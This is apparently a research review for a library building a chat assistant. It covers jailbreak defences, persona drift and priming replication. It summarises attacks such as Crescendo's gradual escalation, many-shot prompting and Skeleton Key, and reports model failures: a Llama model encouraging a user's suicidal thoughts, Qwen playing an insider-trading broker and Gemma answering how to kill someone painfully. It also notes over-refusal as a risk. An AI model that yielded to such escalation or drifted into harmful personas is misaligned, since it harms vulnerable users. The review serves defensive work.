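*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses different sample refusals for each question. The developer stores 50,000 harmful requests with safe replies. A second model finds the stored requests most similar to the user's question, and the software adds a few of them, typically four, to the prompt with their replies. The prompt also includes a written instruction to answer safely, so the method's effect can't be attributed to the examples alone. When someone reports a new kind of attack, the developer adds samples of it to the collection without retraining anything.

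The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against 50 harmful examples. The attack's success rate fell from 34.5 to 0.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 69.0 to 7.8 on Mistral-7B and from 32.8 to 14.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. The reduced rate averaged 7.4 per cent across the three models, compared with 20.3 for a fixed set of sample refusals, so matching the refusals to the question seems to help.

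The defence helped less against Skeleton Key, one of the attacks the researchers treated as new. Even after they added 100 samples of it to the collection, the attack succeeded 20.4 per cent of the time on average, down from 53.4 per cent. With three retrieved examples, it succeeded against Qwen 43.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

The method also nearly doubled memory use, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, and increased the time for a run of general-knowledge questions from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Average scores for general knowledge and maths hardly changed. In programming, Llama's score fell from 61.6 to 57.3 per cent, while Qwen's rose from 67.1 to 78.7. These benchmarks show that the models could still do familiar tasks, but they do not test whether the models could still pick up a new pattern or persona from a developer's examples.

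They also don't test for over-refusal, which is probably the greatest risk for a library. If a reader asked for a history of the opium trade, the prompt would be filled with the most similar stored requests, very likely about making or selling drugs, each followed by a refusal. The paired examples from the previous section are meant to prevent this confusion. A library could store harmless requests with helpful answers alongside the harmful ones, so that the search could find both, but it would have to test whether that weakened the defence.

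### The assistant's own earlier answers

The assistant's earlier replies stay in the prompt, so each one becomes an example for the next. These replies have genuine markers, so removing false markers doesn't affect them. If the assistant has already told a user the usual dose of a cold remedy, it may be more willing to discuss doubling that dose. Similarly, people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect.

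The results for Crescendo are consistent with this. Without a defence, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 32 bad examples only about 10 per cent of the time. Crescendo succeeded against them 46 and 57 per cent of the time, respectively, on HarmBench, and 100 and 88.9 per cent of the time on AdvBench. The two models were fairly resistant to examples supplied all at once but much less resistant to a conversation that escalated gradually. This is not a controlled test of consistency, because the context and wording of the request also change during the conversation and could explain the result.

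Jordan's experiments did keep the final request the same, and answering a neutral question first made models less likely to answer a borderline one. This shows that one helpful answer doesn't always lead to another, but it doesn't rule out a foot-in-the-door effect, because the neutral question was not a smaller version of the later request.

Earlier refusals seem to be less of a worry. Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama a long conversation in which the assistant had refused a series of harmful requests, and neither the original nor the fine-tuned version then gave a truly inappropriate reply. The original's refusals tended to be terse and generic, which a library that cares about tone might not want.

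The library can run a controlled test itself by asking the same final question, such as how many sleeping pills are safe to take, in three versions of the conversation. In the first, nothing comes before the question. In the second, the assistant has just answered a question about opening hours, and in the third, it has just explained how sleeping pills work. If the assistant gives a dose more often in the third version than in the second, the cause is probably its earlier answer about the pills, not just having answered an earlier question.

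### Choosing defences for a deployed assistant

The evidence for these defences comes mostly from small open models. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one, and Chen, Wei and colleagues tested three. Chen, Zhang and colleagues included commercial models, but the newest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind the models a library would buy today. The library therefore can't use these success rates to predict how its own assistant will respond to a pasted thread.

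Some precautions are easy enough to take anyway. The library's software can remove turn markers from anything a reader types. It can also pass documents and web pages to the model as clearly labelled data, which OpenAI strongly advises, using a special block for untrusted text where one is available. It makes sense to limit the length of pasted text too, because the many-shot attack needs room for its examples and few library enquiries run to 30,000 tokens. The developer could also repeat the most important rule after the reader's message, where SafeEnd's refusal worked best. The closest method to have been tested is Self-Reminder, which puts written safety reminders before and after the user's message. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered the average success rate of the 50 harmful examples from 45.4 to 21.3 per cent, but they didn't test the second reminder on its own.

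Giving the assistant no access to the library's borrowing records protects them better than any of these measures, because the assistant then can't reveal what a neighbour has borrowed, whatever examples a reader supplies.

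## Keeping the persona through a long conversation

The assistant may stop behaving like an enquiry desk during a long conversation, even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Suppose a reader spends an hour asking for help with a family history, and the replies grow from two sentences to five paragraphs. Then the reader asks about sleeping pills, and the assistant gives a dose. This would be persona drift, which can affect both a persona a developer has assigned and the default one from training.

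### Why a persona fades

One likely cause is dilution. The library's prompt stays in the sequence of tokens, but everything after it also influences the assistant's replies. If the prompt is 600 tokens long and each exchange adds 200, the prompt makes up half the text after three exchanges and about 11 per cent after twenty-five.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in the internal state of small models. Each model read two different prompts, both followed by the same human-written text, so any difference in its internal state came from the prompts. After *t* tokens of shared text, the difference was roughly proportional to *t*^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. If α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. But the shared text was unrelated to either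 prompt. In a real conversation, the assistant's own replies also carry the persona forward, because a series of terse answers makes another terse answer more likely.

That points to the earlier exchanges as a second cause. On the Bayesian account, each one is further evidence about who is speaking, so a few long replies make the next long one more likely. The user's messages may also count as evidence. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama-2-70B's chat version talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. Within eight rounds, the copy they were testing followed its own instruction less and had begun to follow the other copy's.

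Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one part of a smaller model. The share stayed nearly level during each reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the growing conversation had simply diluted the attention, the share would have fallen during the replies as well.

If dilution were the only cause, a persona should fade equally in all conversations of the same length. If the content of the conversation matters, a persona should last longer when the user keeps asking for it.

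### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) compared these two situations. The study gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including the vampire Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, a clueless office manager. A system message described the character in a paragraph and told the model to speak from the character's perspective and never reveal that it was an AI.

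Each model then had two kinds of conversation, both lasting 102 rounds. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, values and favourite books. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full 102 rounds, and asked the same test questions at each point, so only the history differed between tests. All the conversations fitted within the models' limits, and the longest was about 110,000 tokens.

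A judge model scored the replies in the conversations from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character. In goal-oriented dialogues, all three scores were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in persona-directed dialogues they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. This difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so length alone can't explain it.

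These scores exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a request for a shortbread recipe gives a model less chance to play a vampire than a question about the vampire's childhood. When the models answered the same questions about the character's background and expertise, their answers worsened after both kinds of dialogue, with no significant difference between the two. In a personality interview, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona, and they moved significantly further after goal-oriented dialogues.

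The models were therefore returning to their default behaviour, not becoming erratic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also looked for word patterns that distinguish a model's answers in character from its answers without a persona. By the last round, they found 41 per cent fewer of these patterns (95 per cent confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7).

Playing a character also made the models worse at following instructions. On general requests, they started behind the same models with no persona and caught up as the character faded. But the judge model's ratings on this measure matched a human rater's only slightly more often than chance. Better evidence comes from IFBench, where software checks whether an answer meets a constraint, such as using at least four different conjunctions. Models with a persona were less accurate at most points in the conversation, and their accuracy mostly didn't change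 significantly from the first round, so the persona seems to have reduced accuracy from the start.

The researchers measured safety with XSTest. At first, models in character answered more harmful requests than the same models without a persona, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more harmful requests, approaching the rate of the models without a persona. Refusals of harmless requests rose in persona-directed dialogues and fell in goal-oriented ones. Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat, for example, initially answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds.

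Drifting back to the default assistant made these models safer because several of their characters were villains, who are less careful than the default. The library, however, wants more caution about medicines than a default assistant may show, so drift could mean fewer referrals to the pharmacist.

Larger models lost less of the persona, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a significant amount. Newer models may do better, but the people building the library can't assume that they have stopped drifting.

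None of the eight characters came from example dialogues, and most other research on drift also assigns personas by description, so applying the results to the library's three exchanges is an inference. Examples take up more room than a one-sentence description, so dilution might take longer to weaken them. But every reply that slips back towards the default becomes an example of the default, and these would soon outnumber the library's three exchanges.

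### Which conversations move the default persona

The library's assistant is mostly the default persona with a few changes, so the stability of that default matters too. Lu and colleagues studied it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 character archetypes, from editors and consultants to ghosts and hives, and gave 1,200 answers in each role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal state over the answers that fitted it, then looked for the direction along which these averages varied most.

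In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was close to the professional end. The researchers measured how far a model had moved from the default assistant using what they call the Assistant Axis, which is the difference between the default assistant's average state and the average across all the roles.

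They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model as the user. The models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message seemed to matter most. Its content explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, although the earlier conversation also shaped that message.

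Practical requests could even return a model to its default persona. In one conversation, a prompt had Qwen play a broker of insider-trading tips, and it answered several unethical questions. After several requests for explanations, its internal state had returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the tries. This is consistent with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that personas fade faster in goal-oriented dialogues. Practical requests help keep a model in its default assistant persona, and they seem to weaken any other persona.

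Most library enquiries are practical, so they should keep the assistant helpful, though not necessarily brief. The persona is at greater risk when a reader is in distress. In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually came to present itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

However, coding may not protect every part of the default persona. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models questions such as which programming language they liked best, either after a real coding session or after meaningless filler of the same length. At the start of a conversation, an assistant often says that it has no preferences. A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the coding session than after the filler, so length alone doesn't explain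 the drop.

The drift usually appeared early and did not build up steadily. Its size is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test on 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, five judge models gave conflicting results even on the direction of the drift. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Naming a favourite language is also much less serious than encouraging suicidal thoughts.

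### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent the more serious kind of drift with activation capping, which stops a model's internal state from moving too far from the default. At each chosen layer, the method replaces the state *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the state's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position has fallen to 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v*, which brings the position back to 5 if *v* has length one. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds a vector whatever the position is.

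The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, or roughly 50 per cent according to Anthropic's summary. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. But the researchers used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, which probably makes the results look better than they are.

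There is less evidence that capping works in long conversations. The researchers replayed a few of the worst conversations with capping, and the models then encouraged distressed users to seek support from other people. A library that rents its model can't use the method unless the provider offers it. Capping also holds a model to its default persona, so it would hinder a developer who wanted a pirate persona. Other internal controls may be less reliable for a persona like that, since *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait differently under different personas.

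### Repeating the instructions

Repeating the persona is the simplest remedy for persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Any reminder appeared only in the prompt for the next reply. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

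| Remedy | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviour, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

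The short reminder was only an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt, while the full one repeated the persona description word for word. Reminding the model only after drift appeared worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule, so the library could simply repeat its instructions every few messages.

For the last remedy, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the earlier ratings and wrote a short correction, for example to show more of a symptom that had faded. Over the whole conversation, these corrections reduced the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61 per cent, which is less than the 87 per cent figure suggests. With no remedy, about 8 of the 20 points were lost by turn 8, before any reminder could take effect. The model writing the corrections could also see the ratings that the judges used to measure success. Still, a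 correction such as "your last three replies were too long" seems more promising than a general request to stay in character.

A model may need reminding of its instructions even when it can still recite them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes recalling a constraint from complying with it, and a model can recall one without complying. It is safer to repeat the original rules than to keep changing them. In *SEQUOR* (2026), performance fell by an average of 27 per cent over 50 turns when the user added or replaced constraints at random points, though some of that drop may be because more constraints are harder to follow.

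### Inserting a fresh example

Ding and colleagues tested a short insertion that combined a reminder with an example. The reminder told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences. The example showed it answering a request to list files with a single bare command. These are Claude Sonnet 5's scores, again from 0 to 3, after real coding sessions:

| Text inserted | Score |
|---|---|
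| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Similar exchanges with unrelated content | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder and example | 2.91 |
| The same instructions twice, with no example | 2.99 |

Even unrelated exchanges helped a little, perhaps because any clear break reduces the session's influence on the model. But repeating the instructions restored the persona at least as well, so the example wasn't needed. The reminder also nearly gave the model the answers to the test questions.

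When the researchers tested the two parts separately, the reminder alone restored the answers about preferences, but only about 30 per cent of replies to a request for a bare command followed the required format. The example alone raised this to about 95 per cent but did not change the answers about preferences. The example showed exactly the kind of command being tested, and on four other formats the reminder and example together did no better than an unrelated exchange. For the library, a fresh example of a two-sentence reply might keep answers short, but the library should repeat the pharmacist rule in words.

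The effect of the combined insertion lasted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the top score after 20 more exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed close to it about 100 messages later. Nobody seems to have measured whether repeating a developer's original example dialogues preserves a persona as well.

### Trimming, restarting and training

Chat software often shortens a long history by replacing older messages with a summary. Across 169 such events in real coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found that drift changed by only 0.03 points on average, so summarising neither removed it nor made it worse. They didn't test deleting old messages without summarising them. If the developer has written the examples as earlier turns, software that deletes the oldest messages may delete the examples first, so it helps to check what a library deletes.

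A more selective method keeps the instructions and cuts the model's own long replies. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) illustrates one version with a user who wants every reply to begin with "r". The model followed this instruction at turn 1 but had stopped by turn 4, with or without the method. With the method, it followed the instruction again at turn 10. This single conversation shows little more than that the method can work.

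Restarting the conversation should remove drift completely, because the model's weights haven't changed and the new conversation contains only the original prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, fidelity was highest in conversations with no history, which are in effect fresh starts. However, restarting also makes the assistant forget what the reader has told it. Carrying over a summary would preserve some of that information, but it might also bring back some of the drift.

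A company can also train a model to keep a character. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a model for staying in character over many turns, which reduced inconsistency by over 55 per cent, according to Leins and colleagues. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead trained out five unwanted personas, including a sycophantic one. This moderately reduced general ability, and they didn't test long conversations. For a library that only wants short answers and a referral to the pharmacist, training probably isn't worth the effort. Its software could instead add those two rules after each message from the reader, including the first, and offer a new conversation when the reader changes the subject.

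## What the failed replications of priming studies teach

A developer who puts three example exchanges at the top of a prompt is relying on earlier text to influence later answers. Psychologists have studied a similar influence in people, called priming, for about fifty years. In priming, an earlier stimulus affects a person's later response without the person intending it. Some of the field's most famous results failed to replicate, while others have held up in tests on tens of thousands of people. The implications for prompts depend on which of these results we use for the comparison.

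### Faster recognition of related words

Semantic priming is the reliable kind of priming. People who have just read "nurse" recognise "doctor" as a word slightly faster than people who have just read "cat". The usual explanation is spreading activation, the idea that thinking of one concept partly activates related ones. Wang and colleagues borrow this idea in their work on examples and refusals.

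Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, tested 25,163 people in 19 languages. Each person saw hundreds of strings of letters, one at a time, and pressed a key to show whether each was a real word. On average, people recognised a word about 31 milliseconds faster after a related word than after an unrelated one. The effect was positive in every language. The researchers had fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. An earlier English-only project had found a difference of 23 to 25 milliseconds.

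Although semantic priming clearly occurs on average, it is almost useless for describing one person. When Buchanan and colleagues split each participant's answers into two halves and measured priming in each, the two results barely agreed (a reliability of 0.08, where 1 is perfect).

### Old age and walking speed

Social priming, also called behavioural priming, is the much bolder claim that a passing cue can change how people act. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* lists reports that thoughts of money make people more selfish and that a fishy smell makes them more suspicious.

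The most famous case is *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996). Students unscrambled short sentences, and half the students were given sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". As each student left, a colleague of the experimenter used a hidden stopwatch to time their walk along 9.75 metres of corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average and the others took 7.30, according to PSU Psychology's *Priming effect*.

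Only 30 students took part. The difference was 1.04 standard deviations (*d* = 1.04), and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. A second experiment with another 30 students found a difference of 0.79, according to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a highly critical history of the effect.

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 Belgian students. Infrared sensors timed the walk, and the experimenters didn't know which puzzles a student had received. Students whose puzzles contained old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a small difference in the wrong direction that chance easily explains.

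The researchers then asked whether experimenters could have caused the original result. The 1996 paper reported precautions for the person with the stopwatch but none for the one who handed out the puzzles. So Doyen and colleagues recruited ten new experimenters and told half of them that the old-age words would slow students down, and the other half that the words would speed them up. The first "student" each experimenter tested was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew who had which puzzles. They timed 50 students by stopwatch while the sensors ran as well. These are the average times in seconds:

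| Experimenters expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The students given old-age words actually walked more slowly when the experimenters expected them to. When the experimenters expected faster walking instead, they recorded a difference that the sensors did not detect.

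Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words and the experimenters' expectations both contributed. But experimenters who know which students have the old-age words can treat them differently, and that alone might slow the students down. The groups were also small. Bargh later replied that the experimenter in the original 1996 study had not known who had which words. If so, expectations don't explain its result, though chance still might.

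### Professors, flags and money

In 1998 Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that students who had thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia test than students who had thought about soccer hooligans. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues organised a repeat of the experiment in 40 laboratories (*Registered Replication Report*, 2018), using a procedure that Dijksterhuis had helped develop. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan, then answered 30 questions. A computer assigned the topics, so the experimenters didn't know which topic each student had.

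The main analysis covered 4,493 students in the 23 laboratories that had recruited enough men and women. The professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00). Across all 40 laboratories, it scored 0.02 percentage points lower.

Flag and money priming also failed to replicate in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), a project known as Many Labs 1, which repeated 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. In the original flag study, people guessed what time of day four photographs were taken. For half the participants, two of the photographs included an American flag, and those participants then gave more conservative answers to political questions. In the original money study, a faint picture of hundred-dollar bills behind a questionnaire made people more approving of the existing social system.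 Yarkoni (2013) points out in *what we can and cant learn from the many labs replication project* that this original money effect was nearly a standard deviation.

In the replications, both effects were close to zero on average. Each was statistically significant in only one sample, and BITSS's *A replication example* notes that the significant flag result was in the wrong direction.

Ten of the 13 effects replicated, and some of those also involve earlier material. In one, people saw a number that was far too high or too low before estimating a quantity such as the height of Everest, and their estimates shifted toward that number. In another, the order of the questions affected people's answers. In both cases the earlier material bore directly on what people were about to answer, whereas the flags and banknotes were background. Thirteen effects are too few to establish a rule, but the difference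 is worth remembering when judging examples in a prompt.

### The replication record

In 2012, Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* features priming prominently, wrote to Bargh and other leading priming researchers, urging them to answer the doubts by rigorously repeating their own work. They never ran a joint study, but according to Replication Index, pooling their resources to test 400 people would have given them about a 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.4.

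Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 direct replications of 49 findings, each using the original method on new participants. Only 17 per cent of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction. Replications succeeded in 12 of 18 cases when the team included at least one of the original authors, and in none of 52 when the team was independent. The average effects were 0.40 and 0.002 respectively.

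Researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt, so these 49 could be worse than social priming as a whole. Wenhao Dai and colleagues pooled the wider literature in a 2023 meta-analysis, corrected for bias and concluded instead that the effect is real. But no correction for bias is perfect, as Mac Giolla and colleagues point out. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in Dai's meta-analysis had an average effect of just 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with a robust effect.

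### How a weak effect comes to look strong

Small samples explain much of it. With *n* people in each of two groups, the observed effect is

*d* = *t* × √(2/*n*),

where *t* is the statistic that researchers check for significance. With 15 people per group, *t* must reach about 2.05, so *d* must be at least 2.05 × √(2/15), or 0.75. Any significant result from an experiment of this size will therefore look large, even if the true effect is small or zero. Replication Index estimates the true effect of old-age words at 0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. At 0.42, an experiment like Bargh's would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, and two in a row about 4 per cent.

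Selective publication also makes false effects look real. If 100 laboratories test a cue that does nothing, two or three will find a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. If only those results appear in journals, readers see several independent successes, all with large effects. Over 90 per cent of psychology articles report a confirmed prediction, according to Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026), yet only 25 per cent of the social psychology studies in a large 2015 replication project replicated.

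Failed replications can also be published without being recognized as failures. Dijksterhuis and colleagues tested old-age words in 1998 and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Their paper was about a different effect, which was significant, so readers took it as support for priming.

A researcher who can decide during a study whom to exclude, when to stop and which subgroups to compare will often find an effect by chance. Before the 2018 project, Dijksterhuis and colleagues had rerun the professor study twice and found an effect in men but not in women. O'Donnell and colleagues registered that comparison in advance and found no effect in either. Mac Giolla and colleagues also recalculated the original studies' p-values and found that several results the original papers had treated as significant were between 0.052 and 0.079, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

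Unblinded experimenters can bias a study by changing what participants do. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, and might only make a false result look more certain.

### The appeal to hidden conditions

Albarracin and Dai (2022), in *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*, object that critics generalise too far when they treat failures to replicate underpowered studies from the 2000s as evidence that no priming of behaviour is reproducible. It's true that the failure of one cue doesn't rule out every other.

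Others argue that priming depends on conditions that a replication can easily miss. Bargh suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, and that Doyen and colleagues had used so many old-age words that students noticed the theme. Doyen and colleagues had surveyed 80 people to find words that were locally associated with old age, but some of their students did seem to notice the theme, which gives the second objection some support.

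If hidden conditions switch an effect on in some laboratories and off in others, results should vary between laboratories by more than chance. In Mac Giolla and colleagues' 52 independent replications, chance accounts for virtually all the variation. In the professor study, results from the 23 laboratories also varied no more than chance would predict, although those from the full set of 40 varied slightly more. The result didn't depend on whether students took the test alone or in groups, or whether they already knew the word "hooligan".

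Suspicion is the best remaining candidate. Nearly two thirds of the students in the main analysis thought there could be a link between the writing and the trivia. Among the third who saw no link and no effect on their own score, the professor group scored 2.3 points higher. But O'Donnell and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory, and when they added the other laboratories, the difference shrank to 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

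Without a proper test, defenders of professor priming can explain away any failed replication. Such a test would recruit people who have never heard of professor priming, fix the rule for excluding suspicious participants in advance, and have both the original researchers and sceptics run the same blinded procedure. If the effect appeared only in unsuspecting people, whoever tested them, the defenders would have identified a condition it depends on. Doyen and colleagues similarly suspected that experimenters' expectations mattered, so they varied those expectations in their second experiment.

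### Whether example dialogues are primes

Examples do resemble primes. The library's three exchanges contain no instruction to answer in two sentences, but they may well shorten the assistant's answers. Models also copy things the developer never meant to teach, such as stock phrases.

But a prime is supposed to work without seeming relevant, whereas developers write examples to show what a good answer looks like, and often label them as such. The examples are more like short model replies that a new librarian reads before the first shift. If the librarian then wrote short replies too, few people would call it priming or doubt that it could happen. So the failure of words about old age to slow students down is no reason to doubt that examples can set an assistant's tone.

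The failed replications are more relevant to behaviour that the example dialogues don't show. Suppose a developer hopes that friendly exchanges about renewals and novels will also make the assistant more careful about sleeping pills. For that to work, the exchanges must suggest a character, and that character must then affect the assistant's decision, much as Bargh's explanation required words about old age to suggest slowness and the idea of slowness to affect how people walked. In Dai and Patel's tests and in Jordan's, this kind of indirect effect varied between models.

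The comparison is weakest on chance, the problem that did the most damage in psychology. A student can be tested unsuspecting only once, and students walk at different speeds to begin with. A developer can send a model the same input thousands of times, with and without the examples, and each run starts afresh. The shifts are often large, too, like the 35-point rise in Gemma's compliance when the harmful examples came last. With 100 answers in each condition, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so an afternoon of testing would be enough to rule out chance.

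Large samples don't prevent selective reporting, though. A researcher can try dozens of prompts and publish the one that worked, or leave models out of an average, as in Wang and colleagues' results for role prompts. Scoring can also be unblinded, and a judge model that can tell which prompt produced an answer may be as biased as an experimenter who times participants by hand and knows which ones were primed.

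Some researchers also still start from the old findings. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Bargh's 1996 paper among the foundational studies that justify looking for similar effects in models. Models might still show such an effect, but the walking study gives no reason to expect it.

### Repeated words in language models

Direct tests on language models have mostly looked at word priming, for which the human evidence is strong. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) reports that models are at least as susceptible as people to priming by related words.

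Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, studied a simpler form, repetition priming, in which people or models process a word more easily when they meet it again. They gave 15 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, a series of nouns to classify as living or nonliving. Each of the 182 test nouns came up four times, with between 1 and 15 other words in between. The score was

log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer),

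and priming was the change in this score since the word's first appearance. By the fourth appearance, it had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in the seven base models. With natural logarithms, a rise of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 150.

Forty people did a version of the same task. Their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds and their accuracy rose from 92.3 to 97.1 per cent. The instruction-tuned models behaved differently from both:

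| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word | Helped in all seven | Helped less; did harm in two of eight | Helped |
| Longer gap between repeats | No effect | Weakened the benefit in most | Weakened the benefit |
| Removing earlier answers from the prompt | About 15% of the benefit remained | Repetition did harm in seven of eight | Not tested |

The last row suggests that much of the base models' improvement came from having their earlier answers in context. That is closer to copying than to how a person recognizes a familiar word more quickly. In line with this, disabling the attention heads that look up earlier occurrences sharply reduced priming only in the base models.

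Ren and Wang interpret the difference as a shift from automatic to controlled processing, terms from psychology. The measurements don't require that interpretation, and all the models are far smaller than current commercial assistants. The experiment does show that the same repetition can help one model and harm another, even within a family. Among the tuned Qwen 2.5 models, the benefit shrank steadily with size, and at 14 billion parameters the repetition was harmful.

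### Why a prompt result may not carry over

With prompts, the more likely failure is therefore that a result doesn't generalise. It can be repeatable for one set of examples on one model and still disappear when the developer rewrites an exchange, changes the task or switches models.

More runs don't help with this. Suppose the true effect of the examples varies from one wording to another with standard deviation σ_w, and a single comparison, one answer with the examples and one without, has random noise σ_r. If a developer tests *W* wordings and makes *R* comparisons for each, the standard error of the average effect is

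√(σ_w²/*W* + σ_r²/(*WR*)).

Raising *R* shrinks only the second term. With invented values of 10 percentage points for σ_w and 70 for σ_r, a thousand comparisons using a single wording give a standard error of about 10 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Spreading the same thousand over 20 wordings reduces it to about 3. The same reasoning applies to models and tasks, except that the library needs to know about the one model it will deploy, which it can't learn from an average over other models.

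Ren and Wang's results show how uneven generalisation can be. When they repeated the classification task on Llama 3 with three wordings of the prompt, the contrast between the base and tuned versions held each time, but it was less stable across tasks. In a second experiment, where the models had to fill in the missing word in a sentence, repetition helped every tuned model, including the two it had harmed before. Someone who had tested only one of these tasks, however many times, could have been wrong about the other.

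For the library, short replies are the safer effect to expect, because the example exchanges show them directly. If the developer finds that friendly exchanges also make the assistant more careful about medicines, that finding should be assumed to hold only for those exchanges and that model until someone has tested it with others.

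## Controlling for the order of examples and questions

The library's three example exchanges can go in six orders, and the developer will probably pick one without much thought. Pollsters are far more careful about order, because people can answer a question differently depending on which question came just before it. These question-order effects have replicated more reliably than social priming, though not always, and a developer can use pollsters' methods to control for them.

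### Reporters, Clinton and Gore

In 1950 Hyman and Sheatsley described an experiment in which Americans answered two questions: whether communist countries should admit American reporters and let them send back news, and whether the United States should do the same for communist reporters. People were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had just answered the question about American ones. The usual explanation is that people who have claimed a right for their own side feel bound by a norm of fairness to grant it to the other.

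This was one of the ten effects that replicated in Many Labs 1. Klein and colleagues replaced the communist countries with a more modern rival, North Korea in the American version, and tested 6,276 people. The effect was 0.30 standard deviations (99 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), compared with an estimated 0.16 in the original. Only 13 of the 36 samples produced a significant result on their own, all in the expected direction. Many samples had only about 100 people, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

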